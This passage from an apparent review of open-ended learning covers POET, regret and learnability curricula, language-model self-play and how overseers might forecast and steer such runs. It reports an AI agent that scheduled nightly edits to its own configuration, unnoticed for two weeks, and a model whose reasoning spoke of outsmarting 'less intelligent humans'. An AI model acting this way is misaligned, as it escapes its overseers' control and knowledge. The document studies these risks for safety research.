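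Longer chains of the same mutations produce much harder courses. The first mutation to introduce gaps makes them up to 0.8 wide, and each later mutation can widen them by 0.4. Stumps start at up to 0.4 high and can grow by 0.2 at a time. Wang and colleagues call a course *challenging* if it meets one of three conditions (stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0, roughness of at least 4.5), *very challenging* if it meets two, and *extremely challenging* if it meets all three. A gap of 6.0 takes at least 14 mutations, so an extremely challenging course is at least 14 generations from flat ground. In each generation, an agent had to score 200 on the parent course before the next course could appear.

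Harder courses also take longer to solve once POET has admitted them. POET needed an average of 638 iterations to bring an agent to a score of 230 on a challenging course, 1,180 on a very challenging one and 2,178 on an extremely challenging one.

### Whether the detours were necessary

Wang and colleagues tested whether a simpler method would have been enough. They took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, and trained new agents directly on each, in five runs of up to 16,000 optimisation steps. The best scores were 17.9 on the gaps, 39.6 on the rough ground and 13.6 on the stumps, far below the 230 that POET had exceeded on all three. The best direct runs scored 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a course that mixed gaps with stumps.

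The directly trained agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out. Stopping avoided the 100-point penalty for falling, and every early attempt to jump would have lost the agent points. The courses are therefore deceptive in the same sense as the mazes with dead ends. The optimiser was adequate, since other researchers had already used it successfully on a standard version of the task with easier obstacles.

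In a tougher comparison, the agents trained on a curriculum, a graded series of courses. It started from flat ground and randomly raised the obstacle settings in small steps towards a target course that POET had solved. The agent moved to the next course each time it reached 200, the score at which POET lets a course reproduce. This method often came close to the challenging targets but fell clearly short of the very and extremely challenging ones.

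Each curriculum run received as many optimisation steps as POET had used on the target and its direct line of ancestors, including ancestry through transfers. This is a fair way to compare two routes to the same course, but it leaves out POET's work on all its other courses, which a designer who wanted only one course would also have to run. With 20 active courses and 25,200 iterations, a whole run can use about 504,000 optimisation steps, roughly 30 times as many as one direct run. The choice of targets also favoured POET, because Wang and colleagues drew them from courses it had already solved. They acknowledge that POET, like Picbreeder, cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand.

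Transfer seems to account for much of the result. In three normal runs, POET tested possible replacements for a course's agent about 19,000 times per run, and replaced the agent in 49 to 54 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfers switched off. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses and covered significantly less of the range of possible courses. Six runs are not many, but the drop to zero at the hardest level is hard to explain by chance alone.

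### Enhanced POET

The original POET could only combine a few kinds of obstacle, and a person had decided what made two courses different. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed both, and also set a stricter test for transferring an agent from one course to another.

The new courses come from small evolving neural networks similar to those that produced the pictures on Picbreeder. Each network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, and the program traces the landscape by running the network on one position after another. NEAT, the algorithm used for the maze robots, evolves these networks, so the first landscapes are flat or sloping and later ones are more intricate. In principle, these networks can draw any landscape at any resolution.

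The change to transfers makes lucky replacements less likely. An agent's score varies between trials, and in the original version an incoming agent could replace a well-established one with a single good result. An incoming agent now has to beat the best of the current agent's five most recent scores twice, once on arrival and once after a single training step on the new course. On the old kind of course, this reduced the share of successful replacements from about 50 per cent to 22 per cent. POET still solved courses of the same difficulty and variety, with 80 per cent of the computation. This suggests that many of the transfers in the 2019 runs were probably due to luck, and that their high success rate overstates how often an agent had learned something useful elsewhere.

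### Measuring novelty by how agents rank

Once a network can generate any landscape, stump height and gap width no longer describe the courses. Enhanced POET instead compares courses by how the agents rank on each one. If the agents rank in a different order on a new course than on earlier ones, the new course probably poses a different kind of challenge.

To describe a course, the program tests every current and archived agent on it. It clips the scores to a fixed range, because score differences between agents that both fail outright, or both master the course, are barely informative about learning. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from 0.5 to −0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

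Suppose one of five agents, E, walks with one leg raised. That wastes energy on flat ground, so E comes last there. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg clears them, so E comes first while the other four keep their order.

| Agent | Flat course | Stump course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
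| E | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The squared differences add up to 4 × 0.0625 + 1 = 1.25, whose square root is about 1.12. If A and B had only swapped places, the distance would have been about 0.35. A course that made all five agents slower without changing their order would have a distance of zero and would not count as new, however different it looked.

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking measure on the original courses, for which they already had a good hand-made description. The measure and the description produced courses of the same variety and difficulty, but the measure needed 82 per cent more computation. The researchers consider the extra computation acceptable because the measure works in almost any domain.

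A less obvious drawback of the ranking measure is that it gives the designer less control over the search. The designer has no behaviour description or equivalent to choose, and so cannot ask for variety in one particular respect, such as the hazards a real robot might meet. Such a hazard counts as new only if it happens to reorder the agents already in the run. The designer can still influence the search indirectly through the reward, because the reward determines how the agents rank.

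### Counting what a run has invented

A search without a goal has no obvious measure of progress. Enhanced POET introduced one called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. To count, an environment must be neither too hard nor too easy when it appears, judged against all the agents the run has produced so far, including archived ones. Some agent must also eventually solve it, which excludes impossible environments.

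Over five runs of each version, the original POET's count kept pace with Enhanced POET's at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, as it was running out of new combinations of stumps and gaps. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. They expect that even Enhanced POET's count would eventually stop rising, because a walker of this shape can cross only a limited range of terrain. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, compared with about 10 days on 256 cores for the 2019 runs.

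The comparison shows that the first plateau came from the limited set of obstacles, but it can't show that Enhanced POET would continue indefinitely. The count doesn't measure whether the new courses are worth solving, and it can rise without any single agent becoming more versatile.

That last possibility matters here because the agents were specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80. As expected, most failed on courses much newer than their own, but they also had little success on older ones, and no agent could solve most of the courses. A run therefore produces a collection of narrow agents. Anyone checking them has to examine many separate networks and can infer little about one from another's good result.

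Direct training did no better on the new landscapes. Wang and colleagues selected 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. They tried two training algorithms on each course, both directly and through a series of landscapes that rose gradually from flat ground to the target. Each attempt had the same amount of simulation that POET had used on the target's line of ancestors. Both algorithms handled the early courses, but neither could solve the late ones by either route. Because one of the algorithms was PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the failure is not limited to evolution strategies.

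### Accepting any task that someone can solve

POET took the idea of a pass mark for tasks from minimal criterion coevolution, a much simpler method that Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017. In their experiment, a population of mazes evolved alongside a population of neural networks that were tested on them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The system had no archive, no behaviour description and no score to maximise, yet in a single run the mazes grew more complex and the networks kept solving them.

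Wang and colleagues identify two weaknesses. First, a network that has solved a maze is under no pressure to solve it well. Second, the system deletes any new maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn it with a little practice, so difficulty can increase only by drift. POET's score band of 50 to 300 addresses the second problem. An agent that scores 50 on a course has gone far enough to suggest that training will help, though it has not solved the course.

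This simplicity leaves the designer with very few decisions, mainly how to encode the tasks and what counts as solving one. It also leaves few places to intervene when a run goes in an unwelcome direction.

### Choosing tasks by regret

Another family of methods tries to calculate where an agent has most to gain. The *regret* of an agent on a task is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own score:

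regret = U(best possible agent) − U(current agent),

where U is the expected score. PAIRED, a method from 2020, treats training as a game in which one player designs tasks to maximise regret while the agent tries to reduce it. This avoids a problem with simply choosing the tasks on which the agent does worst, which tends to produce impossible ones. On an impossible task the best possible agent fails as well, so the regret is zero. If the game settles into equilibrium, the theory also guarantees that the agent's largest regret on any task is as small as it can be made. ACCEL, a later method, resembles POET in that it mutates tasks with high estimated regret to get new ones.

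Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly invented task, so PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent for comparison. Other methods use the agent's own records. MaxMC, a common one, takes the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the task and subtracts the score the agent predicts for itself, averaged over the steps of a trial.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether such estimates pick out useful tasks. They trained an agent to steer a simulated robot past obstacles and collected 2,500 layouts, ranging from ones it never solved to ones it always solved. They calculated each layout's *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that layout. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always or never succeeds.

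MaxMC, one of the usual estimates, had no correlation with learnability. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the usual estimates track success rate instead, so agents spend much of their training on tasks they have already mastered. Their measurements support a more cautious conclusion. MaxMC correlated only slightly with success rate, and a second common estimate had a weak correlation with learnability that was largely obscured by noise. The data clearly show that neither estimate reliably identifies the tasks an agent can learn from. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent, which sees only part of its surroundings, predicts its own scores poorly.

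The alternative measures learnability directly. The program generates 5,000 random layouts, lets the agent try them, and stores the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains on an equal mix of stored and random layouts, and the program regularly refreshes the store. This method beat the regret-based methods in all four test environments, including a multi-agent robot task where those methods did no better than training on random layouts.

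In the single-robot task, the new method had an advantage only in the worst cases. All the methods had similar average success across 10,000 random solvable layouts, but the new one did better on the layouts that each method's agents found hardest. A version with exact regret, possible only because the experimenters restricted it to solvable layouts, did about as well as learnability. The theory behind regret therefore holds up, but the estimates fail. Without the restriction to solvable layouts, the same score picked out impossible ones and performed poorly.

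Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a yes-or-no outcome and no randomness. They also warn that generating layouts at random may stop working when the space of tasks is so large that hardly any random task is valid. An open-ended search is likely to end up in such a space, where POET has an advantage because it alters tasks that already work.

### Language models that set their own problems

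Since 2025 researchers have used language models to write the tasks as well as solve them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model as both a *proposer* that invents programming problems and a *solver* that answers them. "Zero" means that people supplied no problems or answers for this training, though the model had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code.

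Each problem consists of a short program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees only some of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. To invent a problem of either of the first two kinds, the model reads some of its earlier problems and writes a different program with an input. Python then runs the program to find the correct output, so the model never grades its own answers.

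The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but it is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds. For tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this rule compares with regret and learnability as follows.

| Solver's success rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regret, for a solvable task | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
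| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rule gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. The reward equals regret except in the first column, where the reward is zero because the program can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one.

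A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of standard coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it trained only on programming problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

Training the proposer to invent good tasks contributed less to this than the design suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average score fell by just 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems, so in this system, showing the proposer those problems seems to have mattered more than training it.

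The designers chose the three kinds of problem themselves and admitted only programs that give the same output every time, which they checked by running each program twice. They also excluded programs that use any package on a list of those that might harm the computer. This confines programs less strictly than Tierra's simulated machine does, because the list blocks only the dangers that someone thought to include. Zhao and colleagues admit that they did not address how to manage such a system safely. One of their models, based on Llama 3.1, wrote in its reasoning that its aim was to "outsmart" groups of machines and "less intelligent humans", and they conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

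### What happens in longer runs

Later systems have extended the approach. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), R-Zero trains a proposer and a solver that start from the same model, and Agent0 applies the idea to agents that use tools. The survey also describes a systematic study in which such training collapses unless something controls which problems enter the training set and something outside the model anchors the reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a similar finding, that the filter on new problems matters more for stability than the design of the reward.

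Many systems use a filter much like POET's. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), for example, the solver tries each new problem eight times, and the program discards the problem if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Half of the training weight then goes to problems the solver got right only once or twice.

A filter on difficulty doesn't guarantee that a problem is worth learning. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such a system for much longer than earlier studies had, on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements, and more than 80 per cent of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that". These theorems had a suitable pass rate but did not help the solver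 with the problems it was meant to solve. Over a long run, rewarding a certain level of difficulty stopped producing useful practice.

Bailey and colleagues changed the proposer's task to writing easier theorems, each related to a specific unsolved one, and added a copy of the original model to grade them for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was this grade multiplied by the difficulty score, so a theorem had to do well on both to earn a high reward. They estimate that with unlimited computation this system would solve 7 per cent more of the target problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each.

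They also found that leaving the proposer untrained worked poorly, because the solver soon had little left to learn from its tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured only a small loss from doing this, but that may be because their runs were short.

The fix brought people back into the process, because Bailey and colleagues had to read the problems from a long trial run, identify what was wrong with them and instruct the grader to mark such problems down. The system also works towards a fixed list of about 3,300 theorems, so it is a directed search that invents its own intermediate steps. It provides good evidence that a proposer can drift, but weaker evidence that the same fix could keep a search without any target on course.

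Drift can also be hard to notice. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer's problems stagnate early in training, around when the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this stagnation.

### What remains for the designer

In all of these methods, the designer still influences the search, but does so by choosing the space of possible tasks, the filter and the means of checking success rather than by choosing individual tasks.

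| Method | Which tasks the search favours | What the designer still decides | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Novel courses on which an agent scores 50 to 300 | Obstacle types, thresholds, reward | Two-dimensional walker |
| Enhanced POET | Courses within a set score range that reorder the agents | Landscape encoding, thresholds, reward | Two-dimensional walker |
| Minimal criterion coevolution | Any task that a current agent can solve | Task encoding, pass mark | Mazes |
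| Regret | Tasks with the largest estimated room for improvement | Space of tasks, reward, way of estimating the best score | Grid worlds, simulated robots |
| Learnability | Tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds | Space of tasks, test of success | Grid worlds, simulated robots |
| Absolute Zero | Valid programs that the solver rarely gets right | Problem types, banned packages, checker | Short Python programs |
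| Self-play with a grader | Clear, relevant theorems of suitable difficulty | Target theorems, grading instructions, checker | Proofs in Lean |

The settings in the last column limit how far the results apply. In all of them, a trial takes few resources, a failure harms nobody, and a program can check whether an agent has succeeded. POET relies heavily on the first two conditions. Each optimisation step tests 512 altered networks, so one of the 2019 runs could involve more than 250 million attempts at walking. Many of these would have ended in a fall, and no real robot could go through that many attempts. None of these experiments tested whether a search would invent tasks that teach something dangerous, and a filter for difficulty would accept such a task as readily as any other.

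The need for a checker is a more basic obstacle for language models. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a program can measure difficulty by success rate only if it can recognise success. Otherwise, a proposer cannot match tasks to the solver's ability, and may swing between trivial tasks and ones too hard to teach anything. The proposer also tends to produce neat tasks like those common in its original training, and to neglect rare ones such as subtle metaphors or unusual paradoxes. A designer who wants agents to learn judgement, tact or good writing by these methods would first need a way to recognise those qualities automatically.

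## Forecasting what a run will produce

A designer who has chosen the task space, the filter and the test for success still does not know what the search will produce. They may want forecasts before a run, to decide whether to start it, and during the run, to decide whether to let it continue. Repeating runs is a practical way to find out which outcomes are predictable, and neither of two theoretical arguments that such forecasts are hopeless succeeds.

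### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues call open-ended systems "intrinsically unpredictable". They base this on the novelty condition, under which some later artifacts will always be harder to predict for an observer whose knowledge stops at time t. They assume that a larger prediction error means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability, so some later artifacts will always have seemed less likely at time t than earlier ones did. If the system makes scientific discoveries, one of these artifacts could help somebody build a biological weapon, and the observer at time t would struggle to predict it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they add, a fixed reward gives at least some idea of what behaviour to expect.

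The argument depends on an observer who stops learning at time t. A real overseer can keep watching, and the definition of open-endedness includes a learnability condition, under which watching longer improves their prediction of any given artifact.

A simple example shows how little the two conditions imply about forecasting. Suppose each artifact is a single number, equal to the previous number plus a random step with mean 0 and variance 1. The observer always predicts that the number will stay where it is, and the loss is the squared error. The expected error at time T, for an observer who has watched up to time t, is then

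L(t, T) = T − t.

The expected error keeps growing as T increases with t fixed, so the sequence is novel, and it falls as t increases with T fixed, so the sequence is also learnable. But the expected error for the next artifact is always 1, so an observer who updates after every artifact never gets better at predicting the next one.

If the steps shrink, so that the nth step has variance 1/2ⁿ, the expected error becomes 1/2ᵗ − 1/2ᵀ. Both conditions still hold, but after seeing ten artifacts the observer can forecast any later one with an expected error below 0.001. If the steps grow, even forecasts of the next artifact get steadily worse. The definition allows all three cases, and only measurements of a particular system can show which one that system resembles.

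An overseer also doesn't need to predict an artifact in full to predict whether it will do harm. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future artifact as its expected harm given what the observer knows at time t. In their account, a safety assessment fails when one artifact's risk is below an acceptable level and a later artifact's risk is above it. The novelty condition doesn't imply such a failure, because a very surprising artifact can be harmless. Their formula also calculates both risks from what the observer knows at time t, so it describes an observer who can already tell that the later artifact is too risky.

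A weaker version of their claim is sound, namely that an assessment made once, before a run, is likely to become less reliable as the run goes on. Sheth and colleagues recommend evaluating the system continuously, with tests that change as it does, and using simulations to extrapolate how it will develop. These proposals are sensible, but they are useful only if some forecasting is possible.

Continuous evaluation only helps if someone looks often enough. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. Observers also have limited memories. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles, who will find the chain rule harder to understand if they have forgotten what a derivative is. A person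 overseeing a long run would have the same difficulty without good records.

### What undecidability rules out

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop, known as the halting problem. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) prove in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* that a strong form of open-ended evolution also leads to undecidable questions.

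They model evolution as a fixed rule that turns each state of a system into the next. A state is adapted to its environment if a short program can work out a description of the environment from it:

K(environment | state) ≤ ε,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program and ε is a limit. For example, an organism is adapted to an environment with food in one place if a short set of rules can turn its genes into the location of the food.

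The system shows *strong* open-ended evolution if its adapted states keep reaching new levels of complexity and never fall back much. The proof's complexity measures give low values to both random and very regular strings, so a system cannot meet the condition just by producing noise.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that no program can identify more than a finite number of the times at which such a system reaches its adapted states. If a program could list them all, that program and the number i would be enough to describe the ith time. The program stays the same length however large i becomes, and many values of i are random numbers with no structure, so infinitely many of the times would have little structure. The system's fixed rule links each state closely to the time at which it occurs, so the states at those times would also have little structure. This contradicts the assumption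 that the states' complexity never falls back much.

The proof applies to deterministic systems that have infinitely many possible states and keep adapting forever. A run on a real computer uses finite memory and eventually ends, so anyone with the program, its starting conditions and its random seed can find out when the adapted states occur by running it to the end. This may take too long to be useful, but the question is decidable. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues leave systems with finitely many states to other researchers.

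The theorem also concerns an exact list of times, whereas an overseer may need only a probability or a general trend. The paper's example of strong open-ended evolution is a system whose rule requires a solution to the halting problem, so no computer could run it. The theorem therefore gives little reason to give up on forecasting a finite run. At most, it suggests there may be no general method much faster than running the search.

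### Replaying evolution

If the best way to learn what a search will do is to run it, an overseer can run it several times and compare the results. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness averages over random variation, and they note that an observer could estimate the average by watching identical copies of a system.

Biologists have used the same method to answer a question that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again. He expected every replay to take a radically different path, as *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* recounts. Biologists cannot replay all of life, but they can start many populations of bacteria from one ancestor and freeze samples along the way.

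Experiments of this kind separate three influences. *Adaptation* is the change that selection produces in all the populations. *Chance* covers random mutations and random differences in which organisms survive. *History* is the effect of what a population inherited from its earlier evolution.

In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues measured the effects of adaptation, history and chance on evolution. They let 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve from the same ancestor for 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose. They then took three samples from each population, moved all 36 to a different sugar, maltose, and let them evolve for another 1,000 generations. The average change across the 36 populations showed the effect of adaptation. Differences between the 12 groups showed the effect of history, and differences within each group of three showed the effect of chance.

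The bacterial populations ended with similar fitness, regardless of history or chance. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended more on both. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the bacteria's fitness more reliably than their size.

In 2004, Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami applied the method to digital organisms in Avida, a successor to Tierra in which self-copying programs earn extra processor time by performing logical operations. When they changed which operations were rewarded, the programs adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness. History mattered more when the new environment was similar to the old one, and adaptation mattered more when the two were very different. This suggests that after a small change to a run's incentives, an overseer should pay particular attention to what the agents had already evolved.

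Frozen samples can also show when an outcome became possible. In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, one of 12 populations of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from samples frozen at different times during the experiment. The ability rarely evolved again, and only in samples from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier mutation had apparently made it possible.

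Biologists call such an outcome contingent. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that the word has two meanings. It can mean that an event is unlikely and hard to predict, or that it depends on an earlier event and is quite likely once that event has happened. The second kind is much easier for an overseer to deal with, because the earlier event can serve as a warning.

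### Forking a run

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed similar experiments for open-ended search. They thought that small changes in the starting conditions might spread through a run in ways nobody can predict, or that runs might differ in their details but reach the same general outcomes. Researchers had studied the roles of chance and history in older evolutionary systems, but not in recent open-ended algorithms or with safety in mind.

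The experiment is easier with software than with bacteria, because a program can save an exact copy of a run:

1. Run the search for a fixed period. To measure the effect of history, do this several times with different random seeds.
2. Save everything each run needs to continue, including its agents, tasks and archive.
3. Start several copies, or forks, from each saved state and give each fork a new seed.
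4. Run all the forks for the same length of time and measure how far apart they end up.

Suppose an experimenter runs a search like POET three times, saves each run halfway through, and continues each saved run in four forks. At the end, the experimenter records the percentage of courses in each fork that have stumps, the percentage that have gaps, and the percentage that have stairs. A course can have more than one kind of obstacle.

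| | Stumps (%) | Gaps (%) | Stairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four forks of history A | 60, 62, 61, 61 | 10, 12, 11, 11 | 5, 21, 12, 18 |
| Four forks of history B | 61, 59, 60, 60 | 20, 22, 19, 19 | 8, 24, 15, 17 |
| Four forks of history C | 60, 61, 59, 60 | 14, 15, 13, 14 | 6, 22, 13, 19 |
| Variance among forks of the same history | 0.7 | 1.1 | 47.8 |
| Variance between the averages of the histories | 0.3 | 21 | 1 |

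The averages for gaps are 11, 20 and 14, and their variance is 21. Some of that is due to chance, because an average of four forks still varies a little. To correct for this, the experimenter subtracts a quarter of the variance among forks:

variance due to history = 21 − 1.1/4 ≈ 20.7.

History therefore accounts for about 95 per cent of the total variance in gaps (20.7 out of 21.8). For stairs, the same calculation gives a negative value, 1 − 47.8/4, so there is no sign that history matters.

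Each obstacle calls for a different forecast. The experimenter can predict the share of courses with stumps before starting a new run, because it is about 60 per cent in every fork. The share with gaps is hard to predict at the start but easy from the halfway point. Even then, the experimenter can only give a range for the share with stairs, such as 5 to 24 per cent.

Repeating the experiment from states saved at different times would show when the share of gaps became settled, as the frozen bacteria showed when citrate feeding became possible. The forks can also show how often an overseer needs to check a run. If forks stay similar for 2,000 iterations and then diverge, a forecast is reliable for roughly 2,000 iterations.

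The main drawback is the amount of computation. If both halves of a run take equally long, three half-runs and 12 forks need 7.5 times as much computation as a single full run. For Enhanced POET, this would take about 90 days on the same 750 processor cores. Three histories are also too few to estimate precisely how much history matters.

Rare disasters are even harder to forecast this way. If none of 12 independent runs does anything dangerous, the chance of danger in the next run could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It would take about 300 safe runs to lower that limit to 1 per cent. Forks of the same history have much in common, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. The comparison also covers only what the experimenter decided to measure, so it may miss a danger nobody thought of.

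### Repeatability with a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how repeatable a search is when a language model does the mutating. The study evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to crash its opponents and be the last one running. The warriors' code and data share 8,000 memory cells, so warriors can overwrite each other and themselves, and a small change in the code can completely change the result of a battle.

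A run starts with one warrior. In the first round, a search tries to find a new warrior that beats it, and in each later round it tries to find one that beats the previous winners. The search uses MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, writes new warriors and alters existing ones.

Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 such runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They tested the winners against 317 other human-written warriors that had played no part in the evolution. They defined a warrior's behaviour as its list of scores against these opponents and represented its code as a list of numbers produced by a text-embedding model. Over the rounds, the winners from different runs became more alike in behaviour and beat or tied more of the 317 opponents, while their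 code stayed about as varied as before.

Kumar and colleagues call this convergence and compare it with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. But they also report that the effect is weak, does not appear in every run and is visible only in statistics over many runs. The runs became more similar but did not reach the same behaviour, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

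Part of the effect may come from how the experimenters measured behaviour. All warriors that beat every opponent by the largest possible margin would have the same list of scores. As warriors from all the runs get better against the same 317 opponents, their lists will therefore tend to become more alike, even if they win in different ways. The design also partly explains why behaviour settles down within a single run. Each new winner is a smaller share of the opponents, so what the search selects for changes less and less.

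Each run began from a different warrior, so this was not a forked-run experiment either, and the differences between runs combine the effects of the starting warrior and of chance. Four runs from each of 24 starting warriors would have separated the two effects with the same number of runs.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a warrior's performance without running it. They fitted a linear formula that uses the numbers representing a warrior's code to estimate the share of human-written opponents the warrior would beat or tie. On warriors not used in the fitting, the formula explained 46 per cent of the variation. That is a good result for such a chaotic game, and measuring the real figure takes hundreds of simulated battles. The formula could help an overseer decide which programs to examine first, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. It also needs a finished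 program, so it cannot predict which programs a search will produce next.

### Broad regularities and particular traits

The results from bacteria and Core War suggest that people can forecast the broad features of a run better than its details. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) similarly reports that when biologists replay evolution in the laboratory, broad outcomes such as which genes change often repeat, but the exact mutations repeat less often. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports the same pattern in viruses, where history affected their genes but not their observable traits.

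Some broad features are stable across runs because programs need them to earn rewards. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) compares Avida runs in which mutations introduced the 28 available instructions at different rates. Three instructions, GET, PUT and NAND, became common each time because programs needed them for the logical operations that earned extra processor time. Someone who knew the reward could have predicted this without knowing anything about a particular run, although chance and history still affected the results.

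The same reasoning can apply to unwelcome outcomes. A designer who rewards a proposer only for difficulty, as Bailey and colleagues did in one long run, can reasonably expect it to drift towards contrived problems. But nobody could have predicted that most of the theorems would have conclusions of the form "this or that". Similarly, an overseer of Enhanced POET could forecast that ANNECS, its count of new courses created and solved, would rise for some time, but not what the courses would look like.

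For more detailed forecasts, recent history may be more useful than distant history. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment with four natural strains of *E. coli* that had long separate histories. The experimenters used each strain unchanged and with one of three added mutations, and let 192 populations evolve in four environments. Both the old differences between strains and the added mutations affected the outcome, but only the added mutations did so predictably. If the same is true of open-ended search, a record of recent changes to the agents would help a forecaster more than knowing their starting population.

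Forecasts of broad features may also become less reliable in longer runs. Blount et al. report that as lineages accumulate differences, selection is less able to make them alike and history matters more. The Core War runs showed the opposite trend, but the aim in every run was to survive in the same game. A search that invents its own tasks can take its agents into different environments in each run, where selection favours different abilities. Its runs may therefore become less alike even if each one remains easy to predict a short way ahead.

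## Steering a run and limiting what it may try

A designer who can forecast the broad features of a run and wants a different outcome has to change the tasks the search can invent, the standard a candidate must meet, the person or model that picks the parents, or how fast the population may change. Most of these controls can push a search towards something, but it is much harder to guarantee that the search will never try a particular thing.

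### The task space and the pass mark

Limiting the space of possible tasks is the firmest control because it takes effect before the search starts. The original POET had only a few kinds of obstacle, so no run could have taught its walker to open a door. The same limit also eventually stopped POET from producing anything new.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything they learn, which may include better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know where between the two a designer should aim.

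Limiting the tasks that a run may try does less to limit the solutions it finds. Ray chose every instruction that programs in Tierra could use, but he did not foresee the parasites that evolved.

POET's pass mark is based on difficulty, but a designer can add other criteria. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into minimal criterion coevolution. Such criteria can also remove stepping stones, because an agent that fails one leaves no descendants, even if some of them would have passed.

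Ecoffet and colleagues propose trying many combinations of selection pressures and task variations to find out which settings steer a search reliably. They also propose training a controller that would receive an exact statement of the ideal objective and choose explicit incentives that lead the search to produce agents that meet it. This would show how far anyone can steer a search, but it assumes that the designer can state the ideal objective exactly, which is usually the hard part. Trying 100 settings once each would also take more than three years at the speed of the Enhanced POET runs.

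### People as selectors

Ecoffet and colleagues list four ways people can intervene: choosing the parents, changing the incentives during a run, stopping an agent that is about to do harm, and breeding the finished agents further. Picbreeder relied on people choosing the parents. Woolley and Stanley later combined human selection with novelty search and found that human input made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing whether human input also makes the products safer.

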